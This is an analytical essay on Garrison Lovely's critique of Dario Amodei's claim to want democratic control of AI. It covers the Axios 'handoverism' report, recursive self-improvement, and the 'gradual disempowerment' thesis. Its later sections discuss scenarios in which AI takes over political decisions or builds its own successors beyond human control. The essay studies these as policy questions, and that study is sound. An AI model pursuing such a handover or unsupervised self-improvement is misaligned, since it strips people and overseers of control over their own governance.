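# The Obsolete newsletter's critique of Dario Amodei's conception of democracy (November 2026)

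## The Axios report and Amodei's denial

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) disputes a claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, that he wants AI to answer to democratic government. Lovely published the article in his newsletter, Obsolete, on 26 November 2026, the day after Amodei made the claim. Amodei was defending himself against a report in which Madison Mills, of the news site Axios, described a willingness inside Anthropic to let very advanced AI take over some human decisions.

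Amodei and other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, and he has run it since. Its product is Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei gave the company's founding principle as "AI should be a force for human progress, not peril." Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work there, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The company went public on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, and Amodei rang in its first day of trading. AFP called the debut record-setting in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Amodei faced the argument about who should control AI in his first full week as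 head of a listed company.

### What the two sides are arguing about

Most of the argument concerns AI more capable than what the public can use today, for which the industry has several terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do whatever a remote worker can do with a keyboard, a screen and an internet connection. He expects a great many copies of it to run at once. In 2024, as Sherwood News reported at the time, he first described millions of models working together as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Superintelligence is more capable still, far surpassing any human in almost every domain.

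Many in the industry expect to get there through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors with less human work each round. An early form of this already exists. Anthropic told investors in its listing documents that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each new version "directly accelerates development of the next".

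If such systems arrive, somebody has to decide how much authority they get. The extreme option is a handover of governance, in which people let AI systems make political decisions for them. The idea had been causing unease for two weeks before Axios took it up. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay of 11 November, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) described meeting a developer at a large AI lab who expected a benevolent machine to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he would have preferred a different outcome, but he saw no other once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more. Teslo, a scientist and writer who had been living in San Francisco for three weeks, found that people around her talked like this quite casually. According to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to a much larger audience on 16 November. Parekh defined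 it as the idea that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI "gently, and by choice".

### The report

Early on 25 November, Mills (2026) linked the idea to Anthropic in *Scoop*, reporting "a common view" inside the company that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. By her account, the reasoning is that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less, or stop. By the same logic, if a machine cures diseases and prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control begins to look irrational, perhaps even unethical. Mills attributed this thinking to "Amodei and others". She listed earlier public remarks of his that point the same way, along with one in which he said people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

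Mills's evidence about Anthropic's staff is anonymous. She cited "sources" and "people familiar with internal discussions", without saying how many there were or what jobs they held. She first described a "common view" but later a consensus "among some employees", which could mean half the company or only a few people. (The day before, Axios had cited more than two dozen sources, but for a different story, about employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubted that certain unreleased models were safe.) Her on-the-record evidence came from a competitor's employee, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He told her that the expectation of a handover, which he calls the "silent consensus", is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He added that some people who hold this view, though not all, think a handover would be good. Ball was describing AI safety circles in general,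 and a prediction at least as much as a wish. His comments support the report's general picture, but the claim about Anthropic still rests on the unnamed sources.

Mills also cited a "product vision slide" from several years ago, which came to light in litigation and summed up the better world that Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She did not say who wrote the slide, for what audience, or how seriously they meant it, so it is weak evidence of company policy. It does suggest that somebody at Anthropic once found the idea natural enough to put in a presentation, if only as a joke.

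In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has argued for human control of AI in many public remarks and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This response covers Amodei's statements and Claude's current behavior but doesn't address Mills's reporting on what employees think should happen after superintelligence.

Mills set Anthropic against its rivals. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, had written on X that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was reflecting on an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), another printing of the AFP story. It dates his post to 22 November, so the breakthrough was presumably the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released two days before. Sam Altman, the chief executive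 of OpenAI, had said earlier in the month that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". He said it was "a terrible sales pitch" if curing cancer meant losing all control and voice in what comes next. Neither man had named Anthropic, as Mills acknowledged, and the clash in her headline is partly her own construction from general statements that she read as aimed at Amodei's worldview.

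Mills also reported that some AI leaders were privately annoyed by talk of giving up decisions because they feared it was feeding the public backlash against their industry. The backlash had reached politicians. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, had told Axios that week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

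### Amodei's post

Amodei posted a long reply on X the same day. He generally stays away from social media, as Jason Ma (2026) noted in Fortune when covering an earlier long post in August. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) was covering the reply by early afternoon in New York and called it Amodei's most significant public statement since the listing.

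Amodei began by denying that he believed people should "surrender human free will" to AI, calling the suggestion "absurd". He wrote that he had published hundreds of pages of essays, and that a constant theme in them was "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Nobody who had read his essays or interviews carefully, he wrote, "could reasonably conclude that I believe anything different".

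Amodei explained the principle behind his denial through a comparison with autocracy, which Amanda Castro (2026) summarised for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. People have long argued over whether a centralised ruler might decide faster and better than a democracy. Amodei answers that even if this were true, speed would not justify giving up self-determination, and he applies the same answer to AI. He would not have society sacrifice either legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". This is a stronger position than saying that machines are not yet good enough to govern, because it would hold however good they became.

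Amodei then accused Axios of conflating surrender to AI "in some grand sense of global governance", which he called "a terrible idea", with "the more prosaic idea" that AI systems, as they advance, can do more tasks from beginning to end without help. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He called his view of these mixed, saying that more freedom for the AI was "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives", but that some deployments might have to slow or stop so that people could adjust to losing jobs.

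He was more guarded about recursive self-improvement. He wrote that "we may want limits", though he did not say where they should lie, and that he did not expect it "to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously". He argued that if AI built its own successors with too little supervision, its abilities could grow faster than people could control or adapt to.

In the last part of the post, Amodei accused some rival AI chief executives, whom he did not name, of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they talked of "human control and agency", or called AI "just a tool", but that their products were no different and they avoided the hard questions behind the phrases. In his view, every AI company sells products that automate more and more work while admitting the risks and adding safeguards. Mills's reporting gives some support to the charge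 of positioning, because executives who worry about a backlash have a commercial reason to talk about human agency. That does not make them insincere, and Amodei also had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, since his company's newly listed shares had slipped below their first-day price that Wednesday.

Amodei responded to the broad claim about "free will", a phrase that appeared in Mills's headline and in the warnings of the critics she cited. She had attributed to Anthropic's staff only the narrower view about "some decision-making power". Amodei also spoke for himself, so he could be telling the truth about his own beliefs while Mills was right about many of his employees. The AFP reporters noted that he did not address his earlier remarks that Axios had collected.

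### Reactions

An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting, that Mills was "one of the best in the business", and that her article had covered Anthropic's response at length. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) preserves a longer version of Mills's second article, which reports Amodei's insistence on human control. In it, people familiar with company discussions again claim that it is common at Anthropic to believe AI will take over decisions now made by humans. That "will" is a weaker claim than the "should" of the first report, and much of the dispute that followed came from people confusing the two.

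Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, for The Next Web, that one competitor, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Elon Musk, who has predicted for years that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", reposted the statement with the comment "Interesting". The rivals differed little on the principle itself. Altman had told a New York Times conference that month that gradually handing society's future to AI was "a terrible idea", the same words Amodei used.

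Writers who follow the industry closely were less easily satisfied. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argued that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's own essays, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the accusation credited the labs with too much foresight. He wrote that most of their leaders know a handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer, so they speak of "doing something democratic" and hope that somebody, perhaps the AI, works out the rest. The only alternative he considered no worse was not building superintelligence.

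### Garrison Lovely

Lovely had reached a similar conclusion well before that week. In 2026 OR Books and Nation Books published his book *Obsolete*, about the AI industry's attempt to replace people and how to stop it. The book's website includes among its press items a Guardian opinion piece from September headlined "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down".

Lovely writes from the left. He wrote the cover story for an AI issue of Jacobin, the American socialist magazine, on how leftists should think about the technology's risks. In Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, he argues that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. He has also written about his time at the consulting firm McKinsey. Unlike many left-wing critics of Silicon Valley, he takes its wildest forecasts seriously. In the podcast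 episode *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), he discussed common ground between socialists and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many people who worry about AI wiping out humanity belong to that movement, which has strongly influenced Anthropic. Lovely therefore shares much of Amodei's view of what AI may become, but disagrees with him about whether anyone should be building it.

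The book has also found readers outside the left. It has blurbs from Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's law on frontier AI, and Greg Conti, a Princeton political theorist and an editor at the magazine Compact. Blurbs are advertising, but these two come from people some distance apart politically.

Lovely wrote the newsletter article quickly by comparison, on the eve of Thanksgiving and within a day of the Axios report, and took one of its main passages from the book. He focused on the second sentence of Amodei's post, about legitimate democratic processes, and asked when the public had agreed to the project. He said little about the anonymous sources or the slide.

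## What the newsletter argues

Lovely's main claim is that Amodei cannot pursue his project and be a democrat about it. A truly democratic approach to AI, Lovely writes, is "incompatible with what Amodei is trying to do", which is to "replace us with machines". Most of the reasoning sits in a single paragraph, and a charge about human extinction comes later in the article. In order, the steps are:

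1. The AI industry is building AGI to replace human labor.
2. For something as transformative as Amodei thinks AI will be, a legitimate democratic process has to start with whether to build it at all.
3. No public ever took that decision, and none would say yes if asked.
4. Amodei went ahead anyway, although he believed that the technology could cause human extinction.
5. Therefore, his work is incompatible with the democratic government of AI that he professes to want.

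Lovely could accept Amodei's denial in full and still make this argument. Even if Amodei and everyone else at Anthropic sincerely opposed letting machines govern, the company would still be building a general replacement for human workers without having asked anyone first.

### The steps

Lovely's evidence about replacement comes from Amodei's own *The Adolescence of Technology*, which described AI as "a general labor substitute for humans", unlike earlier machines, which took over particular jobs. Lovely calls the industry's effort the Obsoleting Project and AGI itself the Obsoleting Machine. The second name also came up in his August conversation with the podcaster Patrick McKenzie, *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Both names imply that replacement is the purpose of the work. Amodei's sentence is about the technology's effect on the labor market,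 and a person can expect an invention to displace workers without building it for that reason. The difference matters when judging Amodei's motives, but it matters less to the argument about consent, since voters asked to approve AGI would care mostly about how it would affect them.

The demand for a prior decision depends on how much AI will change things, and here Lovely uses Amodei's own estimate. A reader who thinks AI is an ordinary product, like a spreadsheet, has no reason to want a vote on it. Amodei can't argue that AI is ordinary, because he opens his January essay by warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He adds that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to wield it.

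But the same passage contains the beginnings of a reply. Amodei calls the period ahead "both turbulent and inevitable", and there is little point in voting on whether to build something that will arrive anyway. Lovely writes as if the choice were real and Amodei, more than "perhaps anyone else", had made it for everybody. He supports this by linking to a piece by the journalist Kevin Roose about the essay that started the AI race. He therefore assumes, without saying so in the argument itself, that a public refusal could have stopped AGI or still could.

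His line "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance" combines a claim about the past with a prediction. He cites no poll alongside the prediction.

The extinction charge makes a complaint about procedure into a personal accusation against Amodei. Lovely calls his decision a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives" and says it has earned him billions of dollars and power to rival that of nation states. As evidence of that power, Lovely points out that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sat at the same table as the leaders of the G7 countries when they met in June. The image is telling, but governments also invite people they fully intend to regulate.

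### Asking the public about details

Amodei could accept all this and still answer that the public already has some say in how AI behaves, and that elected governments will have more later. Lovely spends much of the article arguing against both answers.

Lovely reprints a passage from his book to counter the idea that the public already has a say. He writes that in Silicon Valley, "democratizing AI" usually means making it cheaper, or at best making models reflect their users' values. His example of the better kind is an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, brought together around 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values and conduct the company trains its AI to have. Lovely objects that what happens to the participants' answers is "entirely up to the companies", which makes the exercise little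 more than "market research". He adds that the companies only ask people how they would "tweak" the machine and don't ask whether it should exist.

The complaints about power and scope are separate. If Anthropic committed in advance to adopt whatever the 1,000 people decided, it would address the complaint about power but not the one about scope. The participants would then control Claude's rules but still could not prevent Claude from existing. Lovely's main argument depends on the complaint about scope.

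Lovely connects it to Amodei through two statements Amodei made. In February, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the constitution could one day involve "systems of representative government having input". That would go further than a company panel, because voters can remove their representatives. But Amodei immediately added that he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow", and he cited that slowness as a reason to be careful about AI regulation generally. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Lovely quotes the sentence without analyzing it, but it suits his case well because a say in how people use a technology presupposes that somebody has built it.

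Lovely also mentions that the same essay calls for creating the ability to slow AI progress deliberately, so that safety research can catch up. This fits the critique less neatly, because a society with that ability could influence when more powerful systems arrived, and perhaps whether some arrived at all. That is a good deal more than tweaking, though it falls short of the decision Lovely wants.

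### Waiting for governments

Lovely argues that Amodei puts off government control, citing as evidence the remark to Patel about slow legislatures, a September CBS interview and the timetable in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

In the CBS interview, Jo Ling Kent asked Amodei whether he would be willing to give up the technology to the government. He said he would give it up to "the right combination of governments". When Kent asked if he meant handing over the company, he said a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He was no longer sure about "handing over", and spoke instead of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments. He said this would be "the work of years" and wondered whether it was the direction to go in.

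Lovely concludes that Amodei treats a role for elected governments as a "nice-to-have" that is still years away. He compares that timeline with Amodei's forecast that powerful AI, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could exist as soon as 2027. Amodei speculated in the same essay that a competent official would describe the sudden appearance of such a country as perhaps "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". If both of Amodei's timelines are right, powerful AI could arrive years before the institutions meant to govern it.

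This comparison is the article's best-supported point, because both timetables are Amodei's and Lovely doesn't have to prove him insincere. The mismatch wouldn't surprise Amodei. In June, he compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello and whom two hobbits must somehow rouse before an army cuts down his forest. Amodei treats the slowness of politics as the problem to overcome, while Lovely objects to the people who chose to move faster than politics could follow.

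Lovely then infers, less securely, that there "appears to be no world" in which Amodei would accept "a fully subordinate position" to any government or combination of governments. Yet Amodei's first response to Kent was close to a yes, and he retreated to oversight only when asked a second question. On the day of the CBS interview, the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted another remark by Amodei, that it "has always been very strange" for a private company to be building this technology. Amodei went on to say that the government and the public need "a stake", and gave this as the reason Anthropic had supported regulation. Lovely doesn't quote this remark alongside the others. It counts against the suggestion that Amodei sees public involvement as a mere extra, though having a stake in a company doesn't necessarily mean being in charge of it. Amodei hasn't said in any of these statements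 what he would do if a legitimate authority ordered him to stop, but Lovely reads them as showing that he would refuse.

Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who developed the first nuclear weapons and was "merely open to the idea" that governments should have a say in their use. The journalist Derek Thompson had made a similar comparison early in 2026, when he spoke to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Thompson said that American law forbids private firms to build nuclear weapons, and that Amodei had just likened selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He asked why anyone should then let private firms build AI for profit. Clark answered that AI is "fundamentally like everything", and compared it to a factory that makes cars and scooters, among other things.

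Clark's reply has some force. Unlike a bomb, which has one use, AI has thousands, most of them harmless, so a law written for bombs would fit it badly. But Lovely's point is about who should control a dangerous invention, and harmless uses don't settle that. In his comparison, the imaginary entrepreneur has already built the weapons, and the scandal is that he expects to share control of them. The comparison therefore supports Lovely's case for government authority but not his claim that the public should have decided beforehand.

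### The questions on X

Lovely also put his case to Amodei directly, in a reply on X that he reprinted in the newsletter. Given that Amodei insists on democratic processes, Lovely wanted to know:

- whether Americans, given a democratic choice, would set out to build something "designed to replace their labor";
- whether the public of any country would;
- whether any public would choose to allow recursive self-improvement, if a democratic process existed to decide it.

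For the last of these, he suggested a "Brexit-scale referendum" or a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot study and discuss a question before making recommendations. A fourth question was about something Clark had written.

Either answer to the questions about labor would be awkward for Amodei. If he thinks voters would refuse, he is admitting that he is building something against their will. If he thinks they would agree, Lovely can ask why nobody has given them the chance. Amodei could dispute the description, since "designed to replace their labor" is Lovely's phrase and a ballot might equally mention new medicines. He could also deny that the public should vote on this kind of matter, but the argument would then return to what "legitimate democratic processes" means.

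Recursive self-improvement is a different case because a public decision could still come before it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not yet reached recursive self-improvement, that it "is not inevitable", and that it could come before most institutions are ready. So Amodei can't dismiss a vote on it as too late or call it inevitable. He has written that "we may want limits" on it, and Lovely asks who that "we" includes.

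Governments may have little time to organize any kind of public decision. In May, Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The end of 2028 was then a little over two and a half years away.

Clark has also written that the rest of the world "will surely want—and deserves—a vote over this", which out of context sounds like Lovely's position. He went on to describe a milder procedure of telling many more people what AI developers are worried about, asking how they feel, listening, and then working out policy. He particularly wanted more listening to labor groups, social groups and religious leaders. Lovely would easily recognize this as public input that leaves the final decision to someone else.

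### Facts, forecasts and values

Lovely mixes claims that a reader could check, claims that nobody can yet verify and matters of judgment. The table separates his main claims by type.

| Claim | Kind | Its place in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies are trying to build a general substitute for human labor | Fact, with an interpretation of motive | Makes the project important enough to need consent |
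| No public voted on whether to build AGI | Fact | Shows that Amodei lacks prior consent |
| No public would agree to it | Forecast | Turns missing consent into incompatibility |
| A legitimate process starts with whether to build | Value judgment | Essential throughout |
| Amodei believed the technology threatened extinction | Fact about his beliefs | Adds blame and raises the stakes |
| Companies decide what to do with public input | Fact | Answers the claim that people already have a say |
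| Amodei would not fully submit to any government | Interpretation of his statements | Answers the claim that governments will have control later |

Lovely can draw two conclusions from this material. The weaker is that Amodei is acting without a mandate. This conclusion requires the value judgment about where a legitimate process begins and the fact that no such process took place. It doesn't depend on public opinion, because even if people would have agreed enthusiastically, Amodei went ahead without asking them.

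Amodei could, in principle, get the mandate he lacks. He could pause, support a referendum, win it and then carry on as before with public consent. Lovely rules this out by using the word "incompatible", which means that a truly democratic process could not end with Anthropic doing what it does now. That follows only if the public would refuse, so Lovely's strongest conclusion depends on a forecast about votes that nobody has held. Evidence of public enthusiasm for AGI would badly damage that conclusion, but it would not affect the weaker one, that Amodei has no mandate now.

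Neither conclusion depends on the extinction charge. If AGI were perfectly safe but left most people without paid work, Lovely could still say that the public should have decided. But the danger makes his value judgment easier to accept. Many people who would let a company automate an industry without a vote would want one before a company risked their lives.

The hardest part to test is the value judgment that a democracy must authorize a technology in advance instead of regulating it through ordinary laws as it develops. Polls can show whether people want AGI, and Anthropic's records could show what it did with the views of the 1,000 Americans it consulted, but no such evidence can establish that judgment. Someone who thinks ordinary regulation is enough could accept every fact in the table and still think that Amodei had done nothing undemocratic.

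### Responses

As of 5 December 2026, no public reply to the article from Amodei, Anthropic or another writer was known. Several people kept arguing about the post that prompted it, mostly on other grounds. Williams, for instance, challenged Amodei's sincerity. He wrote that support for a handover is mainstream among effective altruists, and he cited an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community favors one. Such evidence is relevant to what Anthropic's people privately want, but Lovely's argument doesn't depend on it.

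Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* on 3 December that Amodei had since published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave a five-part vision of what AI laws should include and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

The conservative site Townhall came closest to Lovely's subject. In *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, Dmitri Bolt (2026) wrote on 30 November about Amodei's admission that "no one" had elected him. According to Bolt, Amodei explained why voters shouldn't decide AI's future, despite worries about the concentration of power. Bolt was paraphrasing, and Amodei may have put it more carefully. If the paraphrase is fair, Amodei doesn't think voters should settle the questions Lovely posted on X.

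## Automating work and handing over government

When Lovely writes that Amodei is trying to "replace us with machines", "us" could mean people as workers or people as citizens. Amodei has denied only that he wants to replace people as citizens. Lovely's demand for a public decision requires only the first meaning, but the phrase comes just after a reference to a "utopia ruled by god in a box", so many readers probably took it to mean both.

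When an AI system automates a job, such as driving a passenger across town, a person still chooses the job and can take it back. Handing over government means letting AI make political decisions, such as whom to tax or when to go to war. Those decisions bind everyone, so people who distrust the AI can't opt out as they could with a driverless taxi.

Amodei judges automating work and handing over government by different standards. According to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, he supports automation for its results: economic benefits and faster progress in medicine, transportation and energy. He rejects government by AI on principle, as he rejects autocracy. It doesn't matter who designed a cancer drug if it works, but a ruler may have no right to govern even if their decisions are good.

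He doesn't accept all automation, either. He has named two limits, but the one on jobs only restricts how fast automation happens. It could go ahead once people had adjusted.

The limit on AI building its successors is harder to fit into Amodei's scheme. Writing the code for a new model is a task, and software is one of his examples of work that AI can usefully do from start to finish. He wants limits on this task because of what might follow. In January he thought AI might be one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. So he already accepts that people can lose control of much more than a task by automating it, and the dispute is about how many other tasks carry that risk.

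### "A general labor substitute"

Lovely's best evidence about workers is Amodei's line about a general labor substitute, from the section of *The Adolescence of Technology* on economic dangers. Amodei was explaining why he would "bet pretty strongly against" the labor market absorbing AI as it had absorbed earlier machines.

Amodei uses farming as an example of how automation usually affects work. The first machines did part of a farmer's job and made the rest more valuable. Even when machines do 90% of the work, a farmer can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and wages rise. Farm employment collapsed only when machines could do almost everything, and by then people could move to factories. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. The share has since fallen to the low single digits without mass unemployment.

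He expects AI to break the pattern at the last step. A person who loses a job in finance might normally try consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but AI is improving at all three at once. AI also increasingly matches the general range of human mental abilities, which is what he meant by "general", so it will be good at many of the new jobs that would ordinarily replace the old ones.

In context, the line is a forecast that Amodei offers as a warning. He goes on to worry about an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass" and proposes ways to reduce the harm, including better data on job losses, taxes on the winners, and steering business customers toward doing more with the same staff. Lovely cites the line to support the word "designed" in his questions on X, but a forecast alone can't support that word.

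But the essay also contains better evidence for "designed" than the line Lovely chose. New machines usually leave some tasks undone, and people keep their jobs by doing them. Amodei doesn't expect this to last with AI, because companies measure what each new model still does badly and can then train the next one on tasks that target those weaknesses. These companies may sincerely care about the workers affected, but they can hardly call the job losses accidental when they are working to remove the weaknesses that would have kept people employed.

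Amodei has also become more doubtful that comparative advantage will protect human jobs. This is the economic principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he relied on it to argue that the parts of a programmer's job that AI couldn't do would expand to fill the whole job, and he thought programming would survive as an occupation for perhaps two to four years. By January 2026 he thought the principle would start to break down if AI became thousands of times more productive than people, since even a tiny cost of dealing with a human could make the trade not worthwhile. He called his remedies ways to buy time, because "in the end AI will be able to do everything".

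So Lovely is right about what Anthropic is building. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the technology to do nearly all human work, and the company is working to remove the remaining obstacles. The phrase "trying to replace us" describes the motive less fairly. Amodei says he wants powerful AI for advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace, and he treats the loss of jobs as a downside that society will have to manage.

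### What Amodei had said before

Amodei's denial in November would be hard to believe if he had earlier called for machines to govern. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, listed four of his remarks from between 2024 and 2026 as evidence of where he thinks people should step back. Most concern tasks, and some support her case much more than others.

The remark about scientists gives the critique the least support. Mills listed it under education, as a prediction that AI systems would become "the leaders" and would be "ordering humans" around. But Amodei was describing how biologists would work, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He thought AI systems would at first be like graduate students, taking a project from a professor, ordering equipment, running experiments and coming back with questions. A professor who once had 50 students might have 1,000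 AI systems. Then "at some point it'll flip around", and the AI systems would be the principal investigators, who run laboratories.

This was a forecast, and he limited it to "the research side". He said that some of the obstacles in clinical trials were regulatory, "a matter of societal decisions", and he assumed that laws and the drug regulator would still exist. He also stopped himself after talking about turning AI systems loose, and said "harness" instead. An AI that runs a laboratory has authority over people, but it is the authority of a boss, who is subject to the law just as the staff are.

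The remark about safety is stronger because Amodei was endorsing a handover. He told The New York Times in February 2026 that "we really want to turn it over" in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Mills wrote that he had said this repeatedly, though she quoted only that interview. He qualified the remark by saying that society would need time to adapt. His other remark, about people staying in charge even if that meant worse decisions, goes against the reasoning she attributed to him.

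The remark is easy to defend for driverless cars, but the category of life-critical tasks has no clear boundary. It also includes deciding which hospitals to close or whether to evacuate a city. If saving lives is a good enough reason to turn a decision over, a large part of government qualifies. Amodei's later refusal to trade self-determination for "efficiency or security" would keep those decisions with people. He would need to say which principle takes priority when a decision is both life-critical and political, but he doesn't in either remark.

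Mills's summary of Amodei's position on weapons is accurate but misleading. She reported his argument that fully autonomous weapons, which fire without human involvement, might one day be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries had them first. Her summary does not make clear that he was explaining why Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for such weapons. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he says that today's systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" and might shoot a civilian or hit their own side. He did not categorically oppose the weapons, and Anthropic had offered to help develop prototypes in a closed test environment.

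His other objection has more to do with government. Armies have a chain of accountability that relies on each soldier to use common sense. Amodei asked his interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, to imagine one person or a small group commanding ten million drones, and said that somebody had to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no". He called it a fundamental principle that officers should make decisions about war themselves and "not turn it over completely to a machine". Firing a weapon is a task, but in this case Amodei saw that automating it would change who holds power, because soldiers can refuse an order.

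Amodei's remark about money comes closest to what he now rejects. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Deciding who gets what is a large part of politics, so this goes beyond automating tasks. He presented it as one possibility among several, including a universal basic income, and added that the AI's judgment could be "derived from human values". That qualification is weaker than it looks, because a kind monarch's judgments may also derive from his subjects' values without his having to consult them.

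Amodei's 2024 speculation describes a possible good future in which machines make decisions that legislatures make now. It would be unfair to treat this as a plan, but it fits badly with his claim that no careful reader of his essays could think he believed in anything but democratic control. The later essay is more cautious. In it, Amodei hopes that people can use AI to "help us restructure markets in ways that work for everyone", which at least gives people a role.

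Mills could have added a passage from the same January essay in which Amodei discusses four ways a government might abuse powerful AI. He would forbid two of them outright within democracies, mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He finds it harder to draw a line against autonomous weapons and "AI for strategic decision-making", since both have legitimate uses in defending a democracy. For these he asks for extreme care and guardrails, and perhaps for oversight by branches of government other than the executive. Strategic decisions are highly political. An AI that advises a president on them is doing a task, but the president may find it very hard to overrule an adviser that is nearly always right.

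### Losing power without giving it away

Amodei does not want parliaments to transfer powers to machines. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their governments even without such a transfer, simply because AI had taken over their work.

They start by asking why governments pay attention to citizens at all. Elections and constitutions are part of the answer, but states have also always needed people. States depend on taxes, which come mostly from people's work, and on soldiers, police and clerks, who can work slowly or walk out. A government that treats its population badly enough faces strikes, an empty treasury and an army that refuses to shoot. This leverage helps protect people's political rights, though few people think of it as a right itself.

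AI could remove each of these dependencies without anybody intending it. Firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't, and states that keep human analysts and soldiers worry about falling behind rivals that have replaced theirs. Once a government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies and uses machines for most administration and policing, it can neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. It may still hold elections, but it has less and less reason to care about voters.

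Kulveit and colleagues expected the damage to spread from one area of life to another, even if no machine rebels and nobody favors a handover. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on lobbying for laws that make them wealthier still. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, people may find it harder to notice what is happening or to organize against it. Eventually, humans might have no practical way to regain their influence.

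If they are right, automating work can't be kept separate from handing over government, because enough of the first produces the second. Amodei can't easily dismiss this, because he has made much the same argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. If people lose that leverage, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". He said he agreed with others who had written about the problem and worried it was "already starting to happen". Lovely quotes the essay's line about labor but not this passage, which would have supported his argument better.

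One good objection is that pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies fear them, which suggests that votes give people power even when their labor isn't needed. The comparison is limited, since pensioners live among working relatives, and the officials who count their votes and the police who would enforce a court's ruling are people too. Nobody has seen how well elections hold up when hardly anyone works and machines enforce the rulings.

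Researchers have looked for evidence in countries that depend on oil, where governments can also fund themselves without taxing citizens much. Many of these countries are autocracies, and political scientists have long suspected that oil is partly the cause. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods instead of comparing them at one moment, and did not find that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, which is encouraging for countries with strong institutions. But the Norwegian state still needed teachers, soldiers and engineers, and a general substitute for labor would remove that need.

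A more hopeful objection is that AI could strengthen citizens as much as it strengthens states. If everyone had a capable assistant that was loyal to them, it could read every bill, notice when politicians stopped listening, and help people organize. This might work if people acted early. It would help less after workers had lost their leverage, because even excellent advice wouldn't make anyone need them again.

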